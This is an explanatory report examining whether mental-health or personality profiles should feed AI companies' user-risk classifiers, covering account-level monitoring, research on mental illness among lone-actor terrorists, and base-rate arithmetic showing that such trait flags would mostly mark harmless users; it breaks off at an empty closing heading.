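# Do mental-health or personality profiles predict who will misuse AI?

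## What does it mean to score AI users for risk?

Companies that run AI chatbots use automated systems to scan traffic for signs that a user is breaking their rules, and staff review part of what those systems flag. Most of this monitoring looks at what a user asks for. A user-risk classifier is a broader automated system that scores an account on how likely its owner is to cause harm, based on all the account's activity.

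Some people want risk scores to reflect who the user is as well as what the user does, so that signs of mental illness or a hostile personality would raise a score. The idea appeals because people who do terrible things often turn out to have had troubled minds. Whether it would help anyone find such people in advance depends on evidence and some simple arithmetic.

### What individuals misuse AI for

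Misuse here means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this definition to separate misuse from malfunctions, where the system itself goes wrong. Acts of misuse have little in common beyond the use of AI.

Planning violence is one kind of misuse. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, described a Florida woman who faces a felony charge over violent ideas she allegedly told to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Fraud is another. Scammers clone the voice of a relative or an executive and talk the victim into sending money, and some use chatbots to write their messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described scam operations that used ChatGPT to draft messages that might be more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker.

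Hacking covers finding weaknesses in software, writing malicious code and breaking into systems without permission. Criminal groups and state-sponsored teams do much of this, but one person with an AI account can do it too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the evidence of AI-enabled cyberattacks and fraud as strong and reports that the number of misuse incidents is rising rapidly.

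Sexual abuse imagery includes sexual pictures of children and fake nude images of real adults or classmates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Help with weapons ranges from explosives to pathogens. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits using its products to design, make or acquire explosives of any kind, or biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

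These acts come to light at very different rates. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, the American clearing house for suspected child sexual exploitation, in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Over the next three months, it made a little over 200 referrals to law enforcement, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), an article on OpenAI's measures against violence. Reports don't correspond one-to-one with people, and neither figure measures the total amount of misuse, which nobody knows. Most of the evidence comes from databases of reported incidents, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that victims of fraud and abuse often keep quiet out of embarrassment or fear.

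### One message, one conversation, one account

A company can look for misuse at three levels. One is the single message, where a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) checks each request or reply by itself. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of classifiers, each of which detects one type of violation during a conversation. These checks suit requests that are dangerous no matter who makes them, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe.

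Many harmful requests look ordinary, though. A question about when an office building closes is routine in a chat about deliveries, but worrying after the user has spent an hour raging at someone who works there. Conversation-level scoring therefore assesses each message in light of the ones before it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives this as a reason for looking beyond single messages, since one message can seem harmless when the pattern across a long conversation, or several conversations, does not.

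Account-level scoring covers everything one user has done over time. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025), Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explained how Anthropic does this for a version of Claude that can operate a computer. A language model first condenses each interaction to a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). A second pass then combines up to several hundred of those summaries, usually all from one user, into a report on the overall pattern of use. The report includes a grade for possible harm and identifies the interactions behind it so that a human reviewer can check them. They give the example of a click farm, a scheme that defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. One request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site, but thousands of such requests from one account suggest a click farm, a pattern that checking messages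 one at a time would miss.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a user who shows faint signs of harmful intent in one chat, then makes a related request in another, where it looks innocent without the earlier chat. To address this, a model writes a "safety summary", a short factual note about the earlier exchange, which OpenAI uses for rare, serious cases and keeps for a limited time. On internal tests built to be hard, the update that included these notes improved the rate of safe responses by 52% in cases of possible harm to others spread over several conversations. That figure measures how safely ChatGPT responds, not how well anyone can identify dangerous users.

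There are good reasons, unrelated to personality, to look at whole accounts. But an account that someone has used for a year also contains a lot of information about its owner, such as a diagnosis, a prescription, a divorce, a lost job, or a habit of picking fights. A system could ignore most of this when judging one request, but anything correlated with harm is useful for scoring the person. If engineers train the system on past cases, it may learn to use these details even when nobody has listed "mental illness" as an input. This is why the question of traits comes up when scoring accounts and rarely when judging single requests.

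### Traits and behaviour

A feature is a piece of information that a machine-learning system takes as input. Trait features describe who a person is, such as a diagnosis of schizophrenia or a high score on a personality test for narcissism. Behavioural features describe what a person does, such as asking how to reach a named target or opening a new account to get round a ban.

Researchers on terrorism make a similar distinction. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) sorts risk indicators into three groups. Propensity covers what predisposes a person to offend. Situation covers the person's circumstances, including planning and preparing an attack. Exposure covers contact with extremist people, places or settings, and also includes leakage, which means telling someone else, directly or indirectly, of an intention to attack. Propensity is closest to what a trait feature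 captures, while preparation and leakage are behaviour. A stressful event such as losing a job doesn't fit well as either a trait or a behaviour, because it is something that happens to the person.

Other inputs fall between behaviour and traits, and the most important is a user's own statement of suicidal feelings. Typing it is an act on a particular date, and the feeling may have passed a week later. Yet the statement describes the user's state of mind, and a system could easily file it as a sign of illness. Whether it is treated as behaviour or as a trait depends largely on what the system stores. A dated note that the user wrote of wanting to die and to kill a colleague too records alarming behaviour, while a "suicidal" label that stays on the account works as a trait.

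OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million, so those shares come to roughly a million people and half a million people a week, with some overlap.

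OpenAI already estimates from behaviour and other signals whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, and it moves likely teenagers to a more restricted version. Constantin reported in October 2026 that this version would stop giving practical information about weapons even to teenagers who show no violent intent. Unlike a risk score, the age estimate is used to decide what is suitable for a user, which does not require believing that teenagers are dangerous. An adult mistaken for a teenager can also correct the error through an identity check, but someone wrongly scored as paranoid has no equivalent proof to offer.

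### How to judge a test for something rare

People trying to find rare cases in a large population often use five terms from medical statistics. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients for a disease that ten of them have. The test flags nine of those ten, and also 99 of the 990 healthy patients.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 891 | 892 |
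| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of the population that has the property, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the property whom the test flags, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the property whom the test flags, here 99 out of 990, or 10%.

The number that matters to a flagged patient is the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who are real cases. Here it is 9 out of 108, or about 8%. Eleven of every twelve people with a positive result are well, even though the test catches nearly everyone who is ill.

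The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more common a sign is among real cases than among everyone else. The test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9. Multiplying the base-rate odds by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result. Before the test, the odds of illness are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. After a positive result, they are 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is the same one patient in twelve.

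Among 1,000 patients of whom 500 are ill, the same test flags 450 of the ill and 50 of the healthy. Its positive predictive value rises to 90% because more of the patients are ill. A sign can therefore be strongly associated with a condition and still be nearly useless for identifying who has it, if the condition is rare enough.

The same terms apply when the test is a trait. A rule such as "flag everyone with this diagnosis" has a sensitivity and a false positive rate. Engineers usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision", and OpenAI uses those words in a footnote to its estimates of users in distress. OpenAI writes that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. It compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones if the illness affects one person in 10,000.

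### Three questions and a comparison

Whether a user-risk classifier should include mental-health or personality profiles depends on three questions. Do these traits predict misuse well enough to pick out the people who will commit it? Can a system detect them reliably from what people type into a chatbot? And should they count, given what a false alarm does to the person flagged? A diagnosis might be easy to detect, because users often mention their own, and still not predict misuse. Even if a trait did predict misuse a little, it might be wrong for a company to use it. Anthropic forbids customers to use its models to score individuals on their trustworthiness or social behaviour unless those individuals are notified or consent. The rule doesn't cover Anthropic's own monitoring of its users, but the concern behind it applies there too.

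The closest well-studied comparison to the AI user a company fears most is the lone-actor attacker, someone who plans and carries out an ideological attack alone (the press often uses the term "lone wolf"). Both act without a group that the police could infiltrate, and both are extremely rare in the population. Researchers have also studied whether mental-health problems help predict who becomes a lone attacker, since mental illness appears to be more common among lone attackers than among members of terrorist groups. *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour*, a systematic review by Sarma and colleagues, found nine papers that compared rates of mental-health difficulties among terrorists with rates in other groups, though several of those groups consisted of other offenders. Clemmow and colleagues compared 125 lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 members of the public.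 Gill concludes in *Lone-actor terrorism*, a synthesis of the field, that lone attackers fit no socio-demographic profile and that somebody else generally knew something of their motives, plans or intent beforehand.

The studies of lone attackers are only a comparison, and they apply most directly to AI users who might be planning an attack. The attackers acted for a cause, most of them before chatbots existed. A man who runs romance scams for money, or a schoolboy who makes fake nudes of a classmate, may have nothing psychological in common with them. Fraud is also far more common than terrorism, which changes the share of flagged users who would be false alarms.

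## Are lone attackers more often mentally ill?

Researchers nearly always find more mental illness among lone attackers than among members of terrorist groups, often several times as much. Comparisons with the general public are far less consistent. The rate among lone attackers ranges from slightly higher than the public's to more than twenty times higher, depending on how researchers count illness in each population.

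Most of the studies take their information on each attacker from open sources, meaning public documents such as press reports and court papers. Fewer use closed sources, such as police, prison or medical records, or rely on interviews with terrorists. The choice of source greatly affects the results, because a newspaper can only report an illness that somebody noticed and was willing to mention.

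### Lone attackers and group members

The best-known comparison is *A False Dichotomy?* (Corner and Gill, 2015). It matched 119 lone attackers from the United States and Europe, a few of whom had worked in pairs, with terrorists who belonged to groups. Of the lone attackers, 31.9% had a history of mental illness, against 3.4% of the group members. The odds of having such a history were 13.49 times as high for lone attackers.

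Later accounts give different numbers of group members. Silke's 2024 editorial, *Make out that the fellow is insane*, gives 428, while the review by Sarma and colleagues gives 119. The published figures fit 119 better. Four people out of 119 is 3.4%, and 31.9% of the lone attackers is 38 people. Dividing odds of 38 to 81 by odds of 4 to 115 gives a ratio of 13.49, which matches the published figure. No whole number of people out of 428 comes to 3.4%, since 14 is 3.3% and 15 is 3.5%.

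Lone attackers were nine and a half times as likely to be ill (38 people against 4), a smaller difference than the odds ratio might suggest. The odds ratio is also sensitive to small errors in the counts. If four more group members were ill but the sources didn't mention it, the odds ratio would fall by half, to 6.5, which is still a large difference.

*Mental Health Disorders and the Terrorist* (Corner, Gill and Mason, 2016) studied 153 offenders and sorted them by how much they depended on other people. It separated lone actors from "solo actors", who attack alone but get training or equipment from a group. About 40% of the lone actors had a mental disorder, compared with about 20% of the solo actors, just over 5% of people who attacked in pairs and under 3% of group members.

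Other researchers have found the same pattern with a smaller gap. Gruenewald, Chermak and Freilich studied far-right killers in the United States between 1990 and 2010, and Hewitt studied American terrorists of many ideologies. *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2024) covered 143 attackers sentenced between 1983 and 2021. It used specialists' risk assessments, which contain far more information about a prisoner's mind than press reports do. Its definition was also wider, covering mental illness, personality disorder and neurodivergence (such as autism). According to *Study analyzes differences among lone, pair and group terror attackers* (2024), a summary from Nottingham Trent University, 57% of lone attackers met this definition, compared with 45% of those who attacked in pairs and 10% of group members. The figure for pairs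 is far above Corner, Gill and Mason's 5%, but only 20 people in the sample had attacked in pairs.

*Who Commits Terrorism Alone?* (Schuurman and Carthy, 2023) found the weakest contrast. It compared 45 lone attackers with 58 group terrorists, all of them jihadists or right-wing extremists from Europe, North America and Australia. Among those whose history could be established, 9 of 38 lone attackers and 5 of 53 group terrorists had a mental disorder before they radicalised, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The two groups differed far more clearly in social skills. People who knew them described 62% of the lone attackers as socially inept, against 23% of the group terrorists.

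| Study | Lone attackers with a disorder | Group members with a disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Corner and Gill | 31.9% of 119 | 3.4% of 119 |
| Gruenewald and colleagues | 40.4% of 47 | 7.6% of 92 |
| Hewitt | 22% | 8.1% |
| Kenyon and colleagues (wider definition) | 57% of 44 | 10% of 79 |
| Schuurman and Carthy (before radicalisation) | 23.7% of 38 | 9.4% of 53 |

*Psychopathology of Young Terrorist Offenders, and the Interaction With Ideology and Grievances* (Duits et al., 2022) conflicts with all of these studies. It used reports that psychiatrists and psychologists had written on convicted terrorists in five European countries. Among those who had committed their crimes with others, 77% of the young offenders and 69% of the adults had a disorder or clinically relevant symptoms, and lone offenders did not differ significantly. These rates may be high partly because only about two-thirds of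 the offenders had such a report, and courts may order one more readily when a defendant seems unwell. The threshold was also low, since symptoms without a diagnosis were enough. Even so, the result raises the possibility that group terrorists look so healthy in other studies partly because nobody examined them.

Another explanation is that groups turn mentally ill people away. Corner and Gill suggested that recruiters reject candidates who seem erratic, according to Lawless's *Can identifying mental illness stop terror attacks?* (2014). A group has good reason to avoid anyone who might reveal its plans or miss a meeting. *Empirical Exploration into the Discrepancy of Mental Disorder across Group-Actor Terrorists*, a 2016 conference paper, reports a far lower rate of mental disorder among group members than among the general public and several kinds of criminal. Schuurman and Carthy suspect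 that some lone attackers act alone because no group would accept them. If so, mental illness may affect whether a terrorist acts alone more than it affects whether someone becomes a terrorist.

### Lone attackers and the public

A company that scores millions of ordinary users needs to know how attackers differ from the general public, not from group terrorists. The results of that comparison depend heavily on which estimate of the public's rate of mental illness a researcher uses.

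Spaaij and Hamm found identifiable mental-health problems in 40% of 98 lone attackers in the United States. Lawless reported that they compared this with a rate of 1.5% in the general population, which makes the problems about 27 times as common among attackers. *Analysing Personal Characteristics of Lone-Actor Terrorists* (de Roy van Zuijdewijn and Bakker, 2016) found some indication of a mental disorder in 35% of 120 European lone attackers. But it compared this with a World Health Organization estimate that 27% of European adults had a mental disorder in the past year. The attackers' rate was only 1.3 times the public's, and the paper concluded that there was no large difference.

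The 1.5% figure for the public is a poor comparison for Spaaij and Hamm's figure for attackers, which counts every identifiable mental-health problem. The 1.5% is close to the share of people with a psychotic illness, which is nearly 1%, and far below any estimate that includes depression and anxiety. Comparing the two figures will produce a very large gap even if attackers are no more likely than the public to be mentally ill.

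The 27% figure covers a single year, while a press report may mention an illness from any point in an attacker's life, which makes attackers look more ill by comparison. But the World Health Organization also estimates that about two-thirds of people with a mental disorder never seek help. Surveys can find those people by asking about symptoms, whereas journalists writing about an attacker mostly learn of illnesses that came to someone's attention, which makes attackers look healthier by comparison. Nobody knows which error is larger. Clemmow and colleagues, who surveyed the public directly, did find diagnosed disorders more common among lone attackers than among the people surveyed.

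The evidence is clearer for particular diagnoses. Corner, Gill and Mason found schizophrenia in 8.5% of their 153 offenders, compared with about 1% of the public. Delusional disorder (2.0%) and autism (3.3%) were also more common than in the public, while depression (7.2%) and anxiety disorders were less common. Gill and colleagues later studied 49 lone attackers in Britain and found schizophrenia in 10.2%, although some of the same people may appear in both samples. These percentages come from small counts, such as 13 people with schizophrenia and three with delusional disorder in the first study.

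"Mental illness" includes some conditions that are more common among lone attackers than in the public and others that are less common. A count of all diagnoses consists mostly of depression and anxiety, which are widespread in the public and show no sign of being more common among attackers. If the excess among attackers is real, it is mainly in a few rarer conditions.

Rates also differ by cause. De Roy van Zuijdewijn and Bakker found indications of disorder in 24% of religiously inspired attackers, 28% of right-wing extremists and 33% of single-issue attackers. The figure was 63% among school shooters, who were included only if they had a broader social aim. An average for "lone attackers" therefore depends on the mix of attackers in the sample. De Roy van Zuijdewijn and Bakker add that journalists may ask about a school shooter's mental health more readily than a jihadist's, and that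 some communities are reluctant to discuss mental illness with outsiders.

### The Campbell review

The most thorough attempt to combine this research is a review by Sarma and colleagues for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social research. They gathered 73 samples covering 13,648 terrorists. In the 18 samples with usable data on diagnosed disorders, an estimated 17.4% of terrorists had received a diagnosis at some point in their lives, with a margin of error from 11.1% to 26.3%. Sarma and colleagues compared this with a lifetime rate of 29.2% for the public, taken from an analysis of surveys in 82 countries.

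Those figures don't establish that terrorists are mentally healthier than the general public, because the public's rate comes from structured psychiatric interviews and most of the terrorists' rates come from open sources. Results for individual samples ranged from 0.5% to 42.4%, so the average describes few of them. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support the idea that terrorists have unusually high rates of mental-health difficulties, but the data are too weak to show that their rates are normal.

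Sarma and colleagues single out lone attackers as a possible exception. Across 14 samples of lone attackers, 36.1% had some mental-health difficulty, compared with 20.5% across 23 samples of other terrorists, a statistically significant difference. These figures count everything from a psychiatrist's diagnosis to distress that a relative described, so the 36.1% can't be compared directly with the 29.2% of the public who have a diagnosable disorder. Sarma and colleagues judge that even the lone attackers' rate is broadly in line with the public's.

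Studies that used closed sources or interviews found mental-health difficulties in 39.1% of terrorists, while studies that used open sources, such as press reports, found them in 21.2%. This 18-point gap is slightly larger than the 16-point gap between lone attackers and other terrorists. The difference in sources probably doesn't explain the higher rate among lone attackers, because most of the lone-attacker samples also came from open sources, where studies found fewer cases. But it suggests that studies based on press reports miss a lot of illness among terrorists of every type.

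According to the review's abstract, every study had a high risk of bias, but its detailed table lists 50 of 51 papers as high risk and one, by Duits and colleagues, as low risk. Failing a single item on the checklist was enough for a "high" rating. Many papers failed because they did not report how many people had missing information about their mental health, a problem that alone can change a study's conclusion.

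### How researchers decide who was ill

In LaFree and colleagues' study of 1,473 extremists in the United States, the estimated rate of mental illness depends heavily on how missing information is treated. Open sources had information on the mental health of only 284 people, 43% of whom had a history of mental illness. If everyone else is counted as healthy, the rate for the whole sample drops to 8.4%. Silke cites this lower figure as evidence that terrorists have less mental illness than the average American. But it is correct only if nobody in the rest of the sample had a mental illness, and 43% is correct only if illness was as common in the rest of the sample as among the 284. Neither is likely, and the real rate could be almost anywhere between the two.

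Counting people with no mental-health information as healthy can reverse a result. Liem and colleagues compared 98 European lone attackers with 300 people who had killed for non-political reasons. They found indications of mental illness in 36 of the lone attackers (37%) and 47 of the other killers, but had no information on 202 of the other killers. If those 202 are counted as healthy, the other killers' rate is 16%, and the lone attackers' odds of illness are about three times as high. If the 202 are left out, the other killers' rate rises to 48%, above the lone attackers' 37%. Sarma and colleagues examined four other comparisons with murderers and mass shooters, in which the terrorists' odds of illness were somewhat lower, but the difference could be due to chance.

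Even when a source mentions illness, the evidence may be weak. After Martin Couture-Rouleau drove his car into two Canadian soldiers in 2014, neighbours called him "depressed", but no confirmed diagnosis exists. The mother of Edward Archer, who shot a police officer in Philadelphia in 2016, said he had "some form" of mental illness because he talked to himself and heard voices. She may well have been right, but de Roy van Zuijdewijn and Bakker point out that relatives can find it comforting to say afterwards that they always knew something was seriously wrong. Reporters have also learned to look for mental illness whenever someone attacks alone, which could inflate the reported rate for lone attackers but not for groups.

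Psychiatrists often can't determine whether an attacker was mentally ill, because many attackers die at the scene. When psychiatrists do examine a surviving attacker, they may disagree. One psychiatric report found Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, insane. A second found him sane, and the judges accepted the second. A researcher coding Breivik as "ill" or "not ill" therefore has to choose between experts who examined him.

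Population registers, which hold official records on everyone in a country, avoid much of this. *Lone threats* (Rostami, Mondani and colleagues, 2022) used Swedish registers to compare 30 male lone attackers with their brothers and with other violent extremists. Schuurman and Carthy list it among the studies that found more diagnosed illness in lone attackers. *Perspectives on Violent Extremism*, which covers Swedish extremists more broadly, found that severe mental disorders were less common among them than in data from other countries. Registers alone can't solve the field's problems, because few countries have such complete records and few people in those countries become lone attackers.

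### Whether the illness came first

Prison, life in hiding and violence can all damage a person's mental health, so an illness diagnosed in an imprisoned terrorist may be a consequence of terrorism rather than a cause. Sarma and colleagues found ten studies that dated the illness. Most established only that it began before the arrest or the attack, so it may still have begun after the person became involved in extremism. Across the nine samples they could combine, 27.8% of terrorists had a mental-health difficulty that began before their arrest or attack.

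Among lone attackers with a mental illness, the illness usually seems to come before the terrorism. In Gill and colleagues' British study, about a third of the 49 lone attackers had a history of mental illness or personality disorder, and most of those were diagnosed before they took up terrorism. Kasinathan and Parsons (2024), in *Radicalisation in adolescents*, describe a similar finding among 33 radicalised young Australians, not all of them lone attackers. Of these, 42% had such a history, and the diagnosis usually came before any terrorist activity.

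Even when mental illness comes first, it may not be the cause. The strongest hint of a causal role comes from a French clinic for radicalised teenagers, which Kasinathan and Parsons also describe. Four of its 20 patients had a psychotic disorder. Their efforts to convert others to radical beliefs grew with the intensity of their symptoms, and both faded after treatment with antipsychotic drugs. That is good evidence that psychosis drove those teenagers' preaching. But none of the four had been in contact with a member of a terrorist organisation, and none was convicted of a terrorist offence, so their cases are little help in predicting who goes on to attack.

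Larger samples give less support to such a direct link. *Beyond binary* (2024) used closed records on people in programmes against violent extremism and found that psychotic disorders were unrelated to how violent their behaviour was. Personality and developmental disorders were related to it, but only when clinicians had judged the disorder relevant to the terrorism risk. Clinicians who know that a patient planned an attack may be quicker to judge the disorder relevant, which could explain part of that association. *Psychopathology in Dutch women with terrorist behaviours* (2025) summarises the field's usual view that a disorder, if it matters at all, tends to be part of the context of an attack and is seldom its cause.

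Kenyon and colleagues give illness more weight. They argue that the high rates they found call for more preventive work, with particular attention to people who have mental-health concerns and also express support for extreme views. This proposal is narrower than treating a diagnosis alone as a warning, because it also depends on what the person has said.

### Planning while ill

Corner and Gill compared lone attackers who had a mental illness with those who did not. The mentally ill attackers were as likely as the others, and on some measures more likely, to stockpile weapons, train for the attack, pick out particular targets and carry the attack through. They were also more likely to look for someone to legitimise what they intended to do. These findings contradict the assumption, which people often make, that a mentally ill attacker must be disorganised.

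Not all of the mentally ill attackers were socially isolated. They were about 18 times as likely as the other attackers to have a partner involved in a wider extremist movement, although the sample included only 38 mentally ill attackers, so that ratio must be based on very few couples. They had also more often experienced recent prejudice, and more of them were living with long-term stress or facing a major change in their lives. These pressures make it hard to say how much the illness itself contributed, since any of them might push a person towards violence and some could also make an illness worse.

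Corner and Gill's sample includes only people who were convicted or who died committing the offence. Someone too unwell to buy a weapon or keep to a plan would rarely get that far, so the mentally ill people in the sample are probably the more capable ones. The finding about planning therefore shows that serious mental illness does not rule out careful planning, but it can't show that illness leaves the average person's ability to plan intact.

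### The search for a terrorist personality

Before researchers studied lone attackers, many looked for a personality common to terrorists. In the 1970s and 1980s, several writers suggested that terrorist violence stemmed from a personality disorder, a lasting pattern of thinking and behaving that causes serious difficulties. Studies of members of the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not support this. Lyons and Harbinson assessed 47 people charged with political killings in Northern Ireland between 1974 and 1984, and concluded that they were less likely to be mentally disordered than other killers and more likely to come from stable families. Defence lawyers chose whom to send for assessment, so the sample may not represent political killers, but lawyers looking for a psychiatric defence were unlikely to have chosen the healthiest.

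Dhumad and colleagues interviewed 160 convicted terrorists in an Iraqi prison, along with 65 murderers and 88 people from the community. The terrorists' odds of having antisocial personality disorder, a persistent disregard for other people's rights, were about half the murderers' and roughly twice the community sample's, though the difference from the community sample could have been due to chance. The terrorists were also more likely than the community sample to have had serious conduct problems in childhood. This was the only study in Sarma and colleagues' review that compared terrorists with non-offenders, so it comes closest to the comparison needed for prediction. Its findings may not apply to lone attackers in Europe or America.

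Personality tests have sometimes found differences between terrorists and other people. Gottschalk and Gottschalk gave the MMPI-2, a standard personality questionnaire, to 90 Palestinian and Israeli terrorists and to control groups with similar backgrounds. The terrorists scored higher on its scales for paranoid, depressive and psychopathic tendencies, among others. Many of them were in prison when they took the test, and imprisonment alone could make a person more suspicious and depressed.

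Merari and colleagues asked whether different roles attract different personalities. They examined 15 Palestinians whom Israeli forces had arrested on the way to a suicide attack, 12 prisoners jailed for other political violence and 14 organisers of suicide attacks. Clinical psychologists interviewed the men and gave them personality tests, including some that involved making up stories about pictures or drawing a house, a tree and a person. The psychologists judged nine of the 15 would-be bombers to have an avoidant or dependent personality (anxious about rejection, or inclined to rely on others), compared with two of the 12 other prisoners. They found depressive symptoms in eight bombers and one other prisoner, and suicidal tendencies in six bombers and no other prisoner. They found psychopathic tendencies in three of the other prisoners and none of the bombers.

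Groups had recruited these bombers, so they were not lone attackers. The samples are tiny, and tests based on stories and drawings leave a lot to the examiner's interpretation. If the pattern is real, though, it undermines the idea of a single terrorist personality, because the would-be bombers tended to be compliant and sad, while men jailed for other attacks in the same conflict tended to be impulsive.

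The best-known attempt to profile lone attackers is *Toward a Profile of Lone Wolf Terrorists* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2014). Many people hold radical opinions but almost none act on them, and McCauley and Moskalenko asked why a few do. They suggested two profiles, based on three case histories of lone attackers and earlier research on assassins and school attackers, who also mostly act alone. The "disconnected-disordered" attacker is a loner with a grievance and experience with weapons, who often shows signs of a psychological disorder. The "caring-compelled" attacker feels other people's suffering intensely and feels personally obliged to reduce or avenge it.

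McCauley and Moskalenko offered these descriptions as suggestions, and three case histories can't establish how many lone attackers fit either one. Clemmow, Bouhana and Gill instead sorted 125 lone attackers into four types. Impulsiveness and psychiatric disorder distinguished only one of these, the "susceptible" type. De Roy van Zuijdewijn and Bakker concluded from their 120 cases that there is no typical lone attacker.

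McCauley and Moskalenko's caring-compelled profile is harder to screen for than their other one. It involves no disorder, and its main ingredient is strong sympathy for people who suffer, which most parents try to teach their children. Screening for isolation and illness would miss people who fit this profile, and screening for compassion as well would mean looking for two kinds of people with almost nothing in common.

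## Why does a trait that is commoner among attackers fail to identify them?

According to Spaaij and Hamm, 40% of American lone attackers had mental-health problems. That is the chance that an attacker is ill, but a company that scans its users needs to know the chance that an ill person will attack. People easily confuse the two probabilities, which can differ greatly. For example, nearly all professional basketball players are tall, but hardly any tall people play professionally.

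### One hundred attackers among 100 million users

Suppose an AI company has 100 million users, of whom 100 will go on to attack. Suppose it also knows which users have a psychiatric diagnosis and flags them all. Among attackers, the share with a diagnosis is the observed 40%, if every identifiable problem counts as a diagnosis. For everyone else, 25% is a fair figure, because surveys find that about a quarter of the public has had a mental disorder at some point.

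The flag catches 40 of the 100 attackers and misses the other 60, who have no diagnosis. It also marks a quarter of the other 99,999,900 users, which is about 25 million harmless people, or 625,000 for each attacker it catches.

The multiplication of odds used earlier for the clinic's patients is known as Bayes' rule, and it gives the same answer in one line:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

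The odds that a randomly chosen user is an attacker are 1 to 999,999. Selecting users with a diagnosis keeps 40% of the attackers and 25% of everyone else, so it multiplies those odds by 40% divided by 25%, a likelihood ratio of 1.6. The odds for a user with a diagnosis are therefore 1.6 to 999,999, or about 1 to 625,000.

Users with a diagnosis have a 1.6 in a million chance of becoming attackers, compared with 0.8 in a million for users without one. The risk is twice as high with a diagnosis, but it is still far too small to act on.

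Better research on attackers couldn't make this flag useful. Even if every attacker had a diagnosis, the likelihood ratio would rise only to 4, and the company would still flag 250,000 harmless people for each attacker. A sign's likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the sign's frequency among harmless people, so a trait that is common among them is always weak evidence.

A trait identifies attackers better when it is rarer among the public. Spaaij and Hamm's public rate of 1.5% is too low for a fair comparison, but using it gives the trait its best case, a likelihood ratio of about 27. Even then, the flag marks 1.5 million harmless people, or about 37,500 for each attacker it marks.

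### Are attackers really that rare?

Real attackers are probably rarer than one user in a million. Sageman (2021), in *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate*, put the observed rate in Western countries at about three new "global neojihadis" (his term for terrorists acting for global jihad) per 100 million people a year. Hamm and Spaaij (2015), in *Lone Wolf Terrorism in America*, listed every lone attacker they could find in the United States from 1940 to 2013. Fifteen of their 98 cases were police stings. Of the rest, 45 date from 2001 to 2013, about three and a half a year in a country of roughly 300 million people.

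At Sageman's rate, 100 million people would take more than 30 years to produce 100 attackers. If the company wanted to find only the three who emerge in a given year, the diagnosis flag would mark about 21 million harmless people for each attacker it caught.

But these counts cover only ideological violence, and Sageman's covers only one movement. A company would also want to stop a user who is planning to kill a former partner, and including such cases would raise the base rate. One in a million is a reasonable round number for a worked example, but nobody has measured the real rate among AI users.

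Sageman did a similar calculation, quoted in The Intercept (2017). He imagined police across the West applying a profile to 25 million Muslims. The profile would identify every terrorist and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else, so in one year police would arrest all 22 new terrorists and 250,000 innocent people. His base rate of 22 in 25 million is close to the one in a million assumed here, even though he limited the search to the population he considered relevant.

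### A far better test

A hypothetical test with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would be far more accurate than the diagnosis or any other psychological trait could be. It would catch 90 of the 100 attackers and wrongly flag about 100,000 other users. Even with a likelihood ratio of 900, only about one in 1,100 of the users it flagged would be an attacker.

If one person in a million is an attacker, half the flags will be right only if the test's likelihood ratio is 999,999, meaning that it flags attackers at 999,999 times the rate it flags everyone else. Among 100 million people, a test that caught 90 attackers could then wrongly flag only 90 others.

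A much larger share of the test's flags are right if the misuse is more common. Suppose one user in 1,000 commits some kind of fraud, which is again an assumption, and the same test works equally well on fraud. It catches 90,000 of the 100,000 fraudsters and wrongly flags 99,900 other people, so 47% of its flags are right. The number of false alarms is almost the same as before, but there are a thousand times as many real cases to find.

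| Flag | Rates used | Likelihood ratio | Real cases caught | Harmless people flagged | Harmless people per real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis | 40% and 25%, both observed | 1.6 | 40 | 25 million | 625,000 |
| Any diagnosis, with the low public rate | 40% and 1.5%, both observed | 27 | 40 | 1.5 million | 37,500 |
| Far better test | 90% and 0.1%, both assumed | 900 | 90 | 100,000 | 1,100 |
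| Far better test, misuse by 1 in 1,000 | 90% and 0.1%, both assumed | 900 | 90,000 | 99,900 | 1.1 |

The change helps much less when the trait is weak. If 40% of fraudsters and 25% of other users had a diagnosis, flagging everyone with a diagnosis would still pick out 624 harmless people for each fraudster.

### How ordinary people compare with attackers

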